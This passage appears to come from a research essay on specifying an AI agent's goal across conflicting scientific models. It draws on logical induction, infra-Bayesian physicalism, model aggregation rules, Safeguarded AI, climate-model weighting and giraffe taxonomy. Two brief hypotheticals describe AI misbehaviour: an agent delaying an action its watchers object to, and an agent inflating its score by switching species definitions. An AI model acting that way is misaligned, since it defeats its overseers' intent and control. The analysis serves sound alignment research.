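The averaging axiom assumes one probability function over one algebra of events, and inconsistent models provide neither. If an agent puts "the nucleus is a fluid" and "its nucleons move in separate orbits" in one algebra, their combination is the impossible event, which has no value. The agent then has to treat the two models as rivals and weight each by the probability that it is true. But physicists don't think either model is literally true, so austerity would exclude both events.

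The designer could instead use events that both models can describe, such as "the nucleus splits" or "removing a neutron takes more than 4 MeV". These fit into one algebra, but the models may give them different probabilities. Suppose an agent has the second set of values in the table, and one model puts the proportion of carbon-12 diamonds at 99 percent while another puts it at 50 percent. "A diamond is here" is then worth 10 under the first model and 5.1 under the second, and the axioms don't determine how to weight the two values.

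Perhaps the events need not form a Boolean algebra. Bolker (1998), in notes for a symposium in honor of Jeffrey, raised the example of quantum mechanics, where a different structure replaces the ordinary algebra of sets. In ordinary logic, if an electron's spin points right, and also points either up or down, then it points either right and up or right and down. In quantum logic, the first statement can hold even though both combinations are impossible. One theory can therefore contain descriptions that can't be combined. But quantum mechanics has a single rule that assigns probabilities to all of its descriptions, and physicists have no such rule for both the liquid drop model and the shell model.

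London and Mohseni's extension has a similar limit. Their agent begins with a coarse part of one complete algebra that contains every conceivable proposition, so every refinement already has a place in it. They do prove a result that might help when two models conflict. In their example, an agent torn between compassion and honesty may find, by examining one of its options more closely, a version that is better in both respects, so it doesn't have to weigh one value against the other. A designer could similarly look for a version of a plan that rates highest under both models. The theorem guarantees only that such a version might exist.

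Demski and Kosoy disagreed about an even harder case in a discussion of his essay. Demski imagined someone trying to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie, two outlooks that are largely about different things. He thought neither a weighted mixture nor the common ground would be right, and that the person would have to do philosophical work that might never end. Kosoy saw no reason to expect mathematical principles of rationality to settle such a conflict. She would have an AI system learn how people's preferences actually change.

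### What logical induction is meant to add

Demski's preferred version of his proposal relies on *logical induction*, a theory of how to reason with limited computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it computes. For example, if the program has no good way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the statement that any given one is a 7.

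*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) takes its standard for good probabilities from the stock market. Each statement has an imaginary share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A probability of 50 percent means that the program will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Very roughly, the program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading with it.

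Demski would treat utility as another uncertain quantity, whose expected value the agent keeps revising under the same standard. The agent would then not need a utility function. It also would not have to be perfectly coherent from the start, which no real agent can be, as long as its mistakes were hard to exploit.

Such a market can price statements that nobody will prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would only predict which statements have proofs. Logical induction instead considers what a trader's shares would be worth under every assignment of truth values consistent with the proofs so far. As a result, shares in a statement and its negation together cost one dollar. Whether carbon-13 diamonds should count toward a goal is a similar question, since no proof or observation will answer it. Trading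 could make the agent's opinions about it coherent, but it could not select the opinion the designer had in mind.

Demski also warns that a logical inductor might never press the button if waiting has some benefit. It could believe each day that it will eventually press it, because the theory does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. He considers this an alignment problem because people watching the agent might strongly object.

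Logical induction would not make inconsistent models compatible either. If a designer supplied the assumptions of both nuclear models as axioms, the program would eventually prove a contradiction. There would then be no consistent way to assign truth values, and the shares would have no definite value. The designer could run a separate market for each model, but would still have to decide which information may pass between them, as in chunk and permeate.

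In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy agrees that the problem of ontology is real but writes that Jeffrey-Bolker "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and include proofs that agents should follow the method. She thinks Demski expects logical induction to provide all this but has not shown that it can.

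A puzzle from the discussion of the post by Herrmann and colleagues shows why the language matters. An agent wakes on seven days, with no memory of the other days, and chooses one of two envelopes each time. If it thinks envelope 2 is the better bet and always chooses it, the money is in envelope 1 on six of the seven days, and vice versa. The reader who proposed the puzzle concluded that "today the money is in envelope 1" isn't a proper event, although the agent seems to understand it perfectly well. Herrmann and colleagues replied that "today" needs a precise meaning first. "The surface of the nucleus" may also need one before it can appear in a goal.

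### Values attached to computations

Kosoy's own proposal keeps the utility function but changes its input. In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, introduced, value depends on which computations the universe runs. An agent's hypothesis covers both the outputs of programs and the physical state of the world, and each hypothesis can have its own kind of physical state, such as atoms or quantum fields. A procedure called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the physical universe runs. The agent forgets the physical states and combines what remains:

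$$\sum_i \zeta_i \,\mathrm{pr}\big(\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\Theta_i$ is a hypothesis, $\zeta_i$ is its prior probability, $\mathrm{Br}$ is the bridge transform, and $\mathrm{pr}$ removes the physical states. The utility function applies only to the result, so it takes the same input whether the world consists of atoms or fields.

Roughly, the universe runs a program if something physical depends on the program's output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of multiplying 7 by 9, which the universe runs if someone enters it in a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The dependence can also be partial. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The difference is 0.7, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe does not run the program is then at most 1 − 0.7 =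 0.3.

This definition doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent already knows that 2 + 2 is 4, it can't ask how the world would differ if the answer were 5, and every program seems to be running all the time. The agent therefore needs uncertainty without definite probabilities. Infra-Bayesian agents represent this with sets of probability distributions and prepare for the worst one in the set.

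Kosoy and Appel considered a simpler design, in which a translation map connects each physical ontology to the one that defines the goal. They rejected it because the map makes the descriptions of strange hypotheses too short. Once a hypothesis contains a definition of "paperclip", it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red. An agent that favors short hypotheses would have to take this possibility seriously.

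For a diamond maximizer, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamond. The designer chooses a theory, such as classical chemistry or a simple form of quantum mechanics, and the agent counts a diamond as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates a history containing it. The theory can be incomplete and need not be fundamental. Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to handle theories that involve chance. They accept that different definitions of diamond might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

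#### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal more computations. Running more programs therefore can never make things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. This has the strange drawback that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome and an additional world never does any harm. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad.

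Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The table below gives invented numbers for a person who enjoys the red room and suffers in the green one. An agent that prepares for the worst and can never rule out further experiences must rate each case as low as the worst case that includes at least the same experiences.

| Experiences that occur | Utility for the person | Utility the agent acts on |
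|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0 | −20 |
| Red room only | 5 | −15 |
| Green room only | −20 | −20 |
| Both rooms | −15 | −15 |

The agent is indifferent between suffering in the green room and having no experiences. If the red room exists, the agent also has no reason to close the green one.

Kosoy and Appel find this odd, because people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that people should accept the consequences. They also argue that the practical damage might be small, since the agent would mainly go wrong when choosing between the destruction of everything and an even worse future. However, a wrong choice in that situation would be one of the most serious mistakes the agent could make.

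The 2025 article removes the principle. Its *conservative* bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows, so an agent can conclude that a program isn't running. But learning no longer always narrows the possibilities. For example, if a program has two possible outputs, the world has only one physical state, and the agent knows nothing about the output, the new transform implies that the universe doesn't run the program. Once the agent learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run it.

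*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies learning theory as the largest remaining gap, since nobody has proved that a physicalist agent would learn to act well. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

The theory has one clear advantage over the Jeffrey-Bolker approach for a designer with several conflicting models. The model that defines the goal doesn't have to be true, because the agent looks for that model's computations in whatever universe it finds. But, as in de Blanc's proposal, the agent treats its physical hypotheses as rival candidates for the truth, which doesn't suit models that scientists use side by side. A designer who wants diamonds also has to pick a theory of the chemical bond. For the two central atoms of propellane, the agent would look for different computations depending on the theory,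 and the universe might run more than one of them.

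## What should an agent do when its models recommend different actions?

Even when a goal has a clear meaning in each of an agent's models, the models can rank the agent's actions differently because they predict different results. For example, an agent might have two models and three possible actions. Action A is worth 10 according to model 1 and nothing according to model 2, action B has the reverse values, and action C is worth 4 according to both. The table compares five rules for choosing between them. The fourth rule's constraint is that an action must be worth at least 3 in every model. For the fifth rule, we assume that the agent's situation lies within the domain of validity of model 1 only.

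| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value according to model 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | |
| Value according to model 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | |
| **1.** Average with equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| **2.** Worst case | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| **3.** Best in every model? | No | No | No | None |
| **4.** At least 3 in every model? | No | No | Yes | C |
| **5.** Value in the valid model | 10 | 0 | 4 | A |
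| Average after doubling model 2's scale | 5 | 10 | 6 | B |

No weighting of the models gives C the highest average score, because either A or B always averages at least 5. An agent that maximizes its worst-case score would choose C, but only if it can't choose at random. Tossing a fair coin between A and B has an expected score of 5 in both models, which is higher than C's score in either.

The third rule leaves the agent with no action to take. If doing nothing is worth 0, it is worse than C under both models, so the rule needs a sensible default. The result of the fourth rule depends on where the designer sets the limit. With a limit of 5, none of the three actions passes, and with a limit of 0, they all do. An engineer follows the fifth rule when she uses the fluid model for a pipe and the molecular model for salt. This rule gives no answer when two models apply to the same case, as they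 do for the last neutron in lead-209.

### A common unit of value

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling every value in model 2 doesn't change which action that model recommends. But doing so doubles B's average and leaves A's unchanged. Averaging therefore requires a unit of value that means the same in both models.

Choosing the action with the best worst case also requires a common scale for value across the models, although the table doesn't show this. If a fourth action were worth 3 in model 1 and 9 in model 2, C would still have the better worst case. Halving every value in model 2 would lower C's worst case to 2, and the fourth action would then have the better worst case, at 3.

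A designer could rescale each model so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This cancels the doubling, but makes the scores depend on which actions are listed. If the list gains a disastrous action worth −90 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, then A, B and C score 1, 0.9 and 0.94 in model 1, and still score 0, 1 and 0.4 in model 2. B now has the highest average, 0.95, only because the list includes an action nobody would take.

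A designer can more safely take the unit from an observable that both models predict. If both predict a room's temperature, the designer can subtract 3 points per degree in each. A goal about chemical bonds has no such unit, since one theory's bond may not exist in another.

### Averaging models that are all false

Bayesian decision theory normally weights each model by the probability that it is true. Neither of the nuclear models is literally true, so both would get a weight of zero. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave a more general reason to expect an agent's models to be false. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them, and no hypothesis can fully describe a world that contains the agent.

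Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only two models put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.65. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, an agent that started with equal weights has odds in favor of the first model of

$$\left(\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.65 \times 0.35}\right)^{500} \approx 4 \times 10^{11}.$$

The agent is now almost certain of something false, and would risk 55 dollars on tails to win 45. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of confident error as a reason to look beyond Bayesian methods.

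A plain average of the two models' predictions is 0.525, which is much closer to the truth. Averaging helps in practice when errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but this does not depend on the probability that either model is true. If both models err in the same direction, the average is worse than the better model. Weights that work well for one quantity may be wrong for another. The liquid drop model should get substantial weight for the total binding energy of lead-209 and much less for predictions about its last neutron.

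### Models as disagreeing experts

If each model defines the goal in its own terms, the agent is like someone consulting experts who have different beliefs and different values. Philippe Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the example of an insurer who asks a panel of experts which new policy to sell. It seems natural to require that the insurer prefer one policy to another if all the experts do (the *Pareto principle*), and that the insurer's own preferences come from a single probability function and a single utility function, as each expert's do.

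These requirements conflict. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) summarizes a theorem Mongin proved in 1995 for people who follow Savage's theory. If their probabilities and utilities both differ, then under some technical conditions an observer who shares all their unanimous strict preferences must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. No observer can satisfy a stronger Pareto principle that also covers cases in which some of the people are indifferent.

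Mongin illustrates the problem with a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to end the old way of life and looks forward to that. The other group treasures the old way of life but expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Both groups therefore want the bridge. The numbers in the table are invented, and not building the bridge has a value of 0.

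| | Chance that the old life disappears | Value if it does | Value if it doesn't | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Second group | 0.1 | −20 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Observer who averages the beliefs and the values | 0.45 | −8 | 1.5 | −2.8 |

The observer rejects a bridge that everyone wants. Mongin calls the groups' agreement *spurious unanimity* because they want the bridge for different reasons. He argues that their agreement gives the observer no reason to build it, because the observer's reasons can come only from the groups' reasons, which oppose each other.

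An agent that acts only when all its models agree can still go wrong, because the models may favor the same plan for incompatible reasons. Two theories of the chemical bond, for example, might both favor a plan because each predicts that it will produce many structures that the other would not count as diamond. The designer can avoid this problem by applying one utility function to outcomes that both models describe. The models then differ only in the probabilities they assign to those outcomes, and a plan that scores higher than another in every model also scores higher on average.

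Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep part of the Pareto principle by applying it only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. They prove that the observer's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and the observer's probabilities a weighted average of theirs. Under this restriction, the observer can reject the bridge. Mongin instead tested letting the value of an outcome depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. The conflict disappears if this dependence is unrestricted, but then a person's preferences no longer determine their probabilities. When he added an assumption that makes preferences determine probabilities again, a limited form of the conflict returned.

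Mongin also objects to averaging probabilities at all. Suppose an urn holds 10 white balls and 90 black ones. Two people each secretly draw a ball and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 percent, because the total is even only if the other person drew a white ball too. If both answer 10 percent, the average is also 10 percent. But the observer can work out from their answers that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. Averaging can fail in this way whenever the probabilities are based on different evidence, as they are when two models are fitted to different data.

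#### Broome's analysis

Savage's theory suggests another solution, respecting unanimous preferences about final outcomes but not about uncertain prospects. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, doubts that anyone can separate the two. How much a person values a refreshing swim with friends depends on the chance of cramp, and how bad a cramp is depends on the chance of drowning. The solution is unavailable in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which has no final outcomes because every event can be divided further.

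However, the conflict is also weaker in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. In theories like Savage's, an observer can be coherent and respect unanimous preferences only if everyone agrees about probabilities. Broome proves the same result for the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, but he needs two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone's utilities have no upper or lower limit. The second is that for anything one person cares about, something else is equally good or bad for that person while everyone else is indifferent to it. He finds the second implausible, since it would require a prospect that is as bad as nuclear war for one person and doesn't trouble anybody else.

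Without the second assumption, Broome can construct an exception. One person gives an event a probability of 3/8, another gives it 5/8, and the observer gives it 1/2, yet the observer's preferences are coherent and respect every unanimous preference. This is possible because the two people's values are closely linked, so that anything above a certain level of value for one is also above that level for the other. Two models that express the same designer's goal might be linked as closely. If so, Mongin's theorem is less of an obstacle for models than for people, but Broome's exception is a mathematical construction and includes no method for finding a suitable combination of two real models.

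### Preparing for the worst

An agent that can't justify any particular weights could use a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions that includes all mixtures of its members. It then values each action $x$ by its worst expected reward:

$$v(x) = \min_{P \in K}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,[r(x,y)]$$

Here $K$ is the credal set, $y$ is the outcome, and $r$ is the reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest $v$.

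*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains the idea with a well-known puzzle about two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, while the proportion in the second is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins, a preference that a credal set can explain but no single probability can. If an agent thinks that between 30 and 70 percent of the balls in the second urn are red, it will pay at most 30 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars on red, and no more for a ticket on black. It would refuse either ticket alone at 40 dollars, but would buy both for 80 dollars because the pair is certain to pay 100.

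Credal sets, which are sets of probabilities, suit false models because they can turn a precise false claim into a vague true one. The liquid drop model predicts that removing a neutron from lead-209 takes 5.2 MeV, which is false, but it does take between 3 and 7 MeV. An agent could treat each of the model's predictions as an interval wide enough to cover its known errors. But *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a version of the Pareto principle can be incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes even if they all share the same credal set, so using these sets doesn't remove the conflict between people.

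In *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory behind the physicalist agents that Kosoy and Appel proposed, an agent averages as usual where it has grounds for assigning probabilities. It considers the worst case only where it has no such grounds, a condition called *Knightian uncertainty*.

The agent also has to remember what might have happened. Suppose two models each give a light a 50 percent chance of coming on. If it stays off, the agent receives 10 according to model 1 and nothing according to model 2. If it comes on, the agent chooses between X, which is worth 0 in model 1 and 6 in model 2, and Y, which is worth 2 in both. Planning in advance to choose X guarantees an expected value of at least 3, while planning to choose Y guarantees only 1. But if the agent ignored the light-off branch once the light came on, it would switch to Y, because the worst case is then 2 for Y and 0 for X. The infra-Bayesian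 update prevents this switch by adding to each model's score the expected value contributed by the branch that did not occur, which is 5 for model 1 and 0 for model 2.

#### How much does caution cost?

Critics of worst-case choice argue that it would make an agent plan around disasters that people reasonably ignore, such as the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds when choosing a career. Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent can include hypotheses that limit the probability of a stroke, and can learn that one of them holds. It would then assume the worst only about things it cannot learn. That answers the stroke example, but the agent's guarantee still depends on at least one of its hypotheses being correct about the part of the world it describes.

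Aryal and colleagues measured the losses of what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In a risky world, the better machine also occasionally costs the player 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with an estimate of the probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't use one. The table shows each agent's median loss compared with a player who knows which world it is in.

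| Worlds that are actually risky | Bayesian agent's initial estimate | Bayesian agent's loss | Infra-Bayesian agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution protects the agent from a badly wrong estimate, but when the world is mostly safe, the agent loses about 100 times as much as a Bayesian agent that knows this. In a second, less persuasive experiment, one machine pays out between 30 and 70 percent of the time and the other between 40 and 80 percent. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second machine, but the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considers all the permitted rates equally likely does too. The Bayesian agents that did worse had started out certain of one extreme combination of rates.

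Worst-case learning can also take too much computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a learner whose hypotheses only constrain the average outcome of each action, leaving an adversary free to choose anything that meets the constraints. When the constraints and rewards are linear and the actions and outcomes each form a ball, the paper gives an efficient method whose total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing 100 times as long increases the loss only about tenfold. But several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient method, and most scientific models are much more complicated than a set of linear constraints.

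### Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, proposed basing an AI system's safety on several conflicting models. Kolly and Segerie explain an early version of the plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. AI systems and human experts would together write a collection of formal models of the world, because many sciences contain competing theories. Infra-Bayesianism would represent the uncertainty among the models without requiring a probability for each theory, and developers would judge a plan by its score in the model where it scored lowest. Stakeholders would specify limits, mostly on harm, and a program would try to prove that the plan stayed within them.

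The plan thus combined worst-case choice with constraints that hold in every model. These constraints could be quite crude. Dalrymple's example was that you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music. Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether the system would be computationally feasible. As far as they knew, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation.

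Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes a March 2024 meeting of mathematicians. In the months before it, members of the programme's community had identified a structure that combines ordinary probability with uncertainty that has no probabilities, and in which the order of combining independent sources doesn't matter. At the meeting, participants moved toward a consensus that models and specifications should be two separate systems linked by proofs, each with its own rules for combining small parts into larger ones. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, 22 theory projects were to contribute to a dissertation-length definition of the resulting languages.

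In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to give £18 million to an organization that would develop specialized AI systems to use these languages. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that it would probably soon have many of the required abilities. He suggests a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids as a first demonstration. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the money to tools for modeling and verification and makes cybersecurity the initial focus.

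A proof about a plan is only as good as the model it refers to, so plans are much easier to verify for a firewall, which engineers can describe exactly, than for a forest. Ammann lists climate and biodiversity modeling as possible later applications, and suggests that verification there may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

The programme has produced some working models. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and then, according to ARIA, built a software library and mathematical models of those chains. The programme has not built the large collection of competing world models, and a common language that can express both kinds of uncertainty is still an aim in the 2026 thesis. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as closed, including Kosoy's learning theory project and one on the core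 representation for the whole programme.

### One temperature target, many climate models

Governments already pursue a single goal using many conflicting models. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every global climate model calculates temperature, so the target makes sense in all of them and has the same unit. But the models disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause.

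Climate modeling groups around the world run the same scenarios to compare results, and the sixth round of this project is called CMIP6. Researchers usually measure a model's response by its *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide concentration doubles. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues calculated sensitivities between 1.8 and 5.6°C for 27 CMIP6 models, ten of which were above 4.5°C. The highest sensitivity in the previous round was 4.7°C. Much of the increase came from how the new models simulate clouds. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) combined evidence from physics, recent warming and ancient climates, and put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues called the mismatch between the high-sensitivity models and this range the "hot model" problem in a 2022 article in *Nature*.

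A simple formula shows what this means for the target. If a model's sensitivity is $S$ and the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialization was 280 parts per million, the highest concentration that keeps eventual warming to 2°C is approximately

$$C = 280 \times 2^{\,2/S}.$$

This calculation ignores other greenhouse gases and assumes the concentration stays at $C$ for centuries. The limit is 605 parts per million for the coolest of the 27 models, 444 for the IPCC's best estimate, and 359 for the hottest. The carbon dioxide concentration passed 359 in the mid-1990s. Governments that insisted on meeting the target in every model would have to bring it back down to that level. They would also have to tighten the limit whenever a modeling group released a hotter model, even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

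Climate scientists had often given every model one vote, which let the hot models pull the average up. It also counted some models almost twice, because modeling groups share code. Lukas Brunner and colleagues (2020) tackled both problems with weights proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}.$$

$D_i$ measures how far model $i$ is from observations of the past climate, and $S_{ij}$ measures how far it is from model $j$. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ determine how quickly the weights change with these distances. The numerator is larger for more accurate models, and the denominator lowers a model's weight when other models resemble it. If two models are identical and unlike all the others, each gets half the weight it would have had alone, much as shared atoms count half in each model of the silicon crack.

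This weighting lowered the average warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7°C in a scenario with very high emissions, and by 0.1 degrees, to 1.0°C, in one with strong climate policies. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues (2020) used only the warming trend of recent decades and obtained a similar correction of just over 14 percent by about 2090 under high emissions. Brunner and colleagues also tested their method by pretending that one of the older models was the real world and predicting its future from its past. The weights improved these predictions by about 17 percent on average. But the test can't reveal errors that all the models share, and the designer of the weights still has to choose the observations and the two constants.

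The IPCC's carbon budgets are a compromise between following the average model and following the worst one. The IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, people could emit another 1,350 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have a 50 percent chance of staying below 2°C, or 900 billion tonnes for an 83 percent chance. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, the larger budget would last about 34 years and the smaller about 22. Governments can choose how cautious to be without relying on one extreme model, but the percentages depend on how scientists weigh the evidence.

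Hausfather and colleagues suggested that researchers keep using the hot models but, in studies of droughts or heat waves, report what happens at 2°C of warming instead of what happens in 2060. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but the regional changes it simulates at that point are often similar to those in other models. Researchers can use the model for the effects of warming and rely on other evidence for the timing. This works less well for sea level, which depends on how long the warming has lasted as well as how much there has been.

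## When models draw a valued category differently, who decides what counts?

A temperature target means the same thing in every climate model, but the meaning of a goal about species depends on how biologists define a species. They use several definitions, which can sort the same animals into different groups.

Under the biological species concept, a species is a set of populations that breed with one another but not with outsiders. Under the phylogenetic species concept, it is the smallest group of organisms that share an ancestor and have some consistent trait that sets them apart. The birds on a remote mountain might have a distinctive patch of color and still be able to breed with their neighbors in the valley. They would be a separate species under the second concept but not the first.

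In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) searched the literature for groups of organisms that biologists had classified both with a phylogenetic species concept and with another. Biologists using the phylogenetic concept counted 48 percent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. At that rate, a promise to protect every species in a region would cover 148 species instead of 100, although the organisms would be the same. If the budget stayed the same, average spending per species would fall by about a third. An agent whose goal was to increase the number of surviving species could raise its score by almost half just by switching to the phylogenetic concept.

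### One giraffe or four?

For more than 260 years, zoologists generally classified all giraffes as one species. In August 2025 a specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which maintains the Red List of threatened species, recognized four: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. The group's review, *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* (2025), covers genetic, anatomical and geographic evidence. The reviewers used the Traffic Light System, which IUCN describes as a way to assess how distinct a group of animals is by combining several lines of evidence.

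The New York Times (2025) describes two of the studies behind the decision. One found that giraffe DNA falls into four main branches, which have interbred little since they diverged about 280,000 years ago. The other compared 515 skulls and found that the hornlike growths differ between the four groups. But Rasmus Heller, who carried out the DNA study, told the newspaper that the groups have mixed from time to time. Reticulated giraffes descend about equally from northern and southern ones. He thinks someone could reasonably conclude that giraffes are one species or several. Fred Bercovitch, another giraffe expert, would recognize eight. Part of the disagreement is about how much separation makes a species, which more data would not settle.

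The number of species affects how threatened giraffes appear to be. The total population fell by about 40 percent between 1985 and 2015, and in 2016 IUCN classified the single species as vulnerable, the mildest of its three categories of threat. After giraffes were split into four species, preliminary data suggested that three were threatened. Earlier assessments of subspecies had already shown that the level of threat varied widely within the single species. About two years after the 2016 decision, San Diego Zoo's *As the World’s Giraffe Population Continues to Drop* reported that Kordofan and Nubian giraffes were critically endangered while Angolan giraffes were of least concern. National Geographic's *Masai giraffes declared endangered* reported that IUCN found Masai giraffes endangered when it first assessed them separately.

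Suppose an agent can save either all the northern giraffes or all the southern ones, but not both. The table shows what the world would lose in each case, using population figures from 2025 and the subspecies that the US government recognizes.

| What the goal counts | Loss if northern giraffes die out | Loss if southern giraffes die out | Group the agent saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual giraffes | 7,037 | 68,837 | Southern |
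| Species, if all giraffes are one species | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Species, if there are four | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Subspecies | 3 | 2 | Northern |

The agent could know everything about giraffes and still not know which group to save.

### How laws handle disputed species

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing the Giraffe* (2024) proposes protecting giraffes under the Endangered Species Act. The agency recognized four giraffe species, while IUCN's Red List and CITES, the treaty on international wildlife trade, still recognized only one at the time.

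The conservation groups that petitioned for the listing in 2017 asked the agency to list the giraffe as a single species. Because the taxonomy was changing, they added an alternate request that, if the consensus changed, the agency list every subspecies or distinct population as at least threatened. In effect, they stated their goal in two ontologies in advance, which works only for changes that someone can foresee.

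The Act also allows the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to protect groups smaller than a species. The agency proposed to list the three subspecies of northern giraffe as endangered, and the reticulated and Masai giraffes as threatened. Protection depends less on which groups count as full species, but it still depends on where biologists draw the lines between subspecies. For example, IUCN had rated Rothschild's giraffe as only near threatened. The agency no longer recognizes it as a separate subspecies, because a 2016 analysis could not distinguish it from the critically endangered Nubian giraffe. Rothschild's giraffes would therefore count as endangered under the proposal. Courts can also overturn such listings. In February 2026 the agency removed two populations of the lesser prairie-chicken, a kind of grouse, from its list to comply with a court order.

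The agency concluded that the southern giraffe is neither endangered nor threatened, but proposed to treat it as threatened anyway because it looks like other giraffes. The Act allows this because protecting look-alikes makes the law easier to enforce. Every giraffe would therefore get some protection, whether there were one, four or eight species. This is probably the most useful of these methods for someone specifying a goal, because it determines what to do about the disputed animals without first deciding how many species there are.

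Whether such methods preserve the law's original aim depends on what that aim was. If lawmakers wanted to preserve separate lines of descent, the new taxonomy identifies more precisely what to protect. If they wanted giraffes to remain on the African grasslands, the split changes the targets for reasons unrelated to that aim. The Act requires the agency to decide whether a species is endangered based solely on scientific and commercial data, but data cannot determine which of these aims matters more. Agapow (2005), in *Species*, calls species the currency in the political economy of biodiversity. He warns that the conservation worth of hybrids and subspecies will rise and fall with their taxonomic rank.

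### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Arbital argues that redefining a valued category in terms of finer parts can settle moral questions without anyone noticing. The diamond maximizer has this problem when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The original goal doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 atom counts, because its designer didn't know about neutrons.

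Whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts depends on why the designer wanted diamonds. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Someone who wanted diamonds to last forever would have a reason to exclude it, while someone who wanted a cutting tool might not care. A goal that contains only the definition of diamond includes neither reason.

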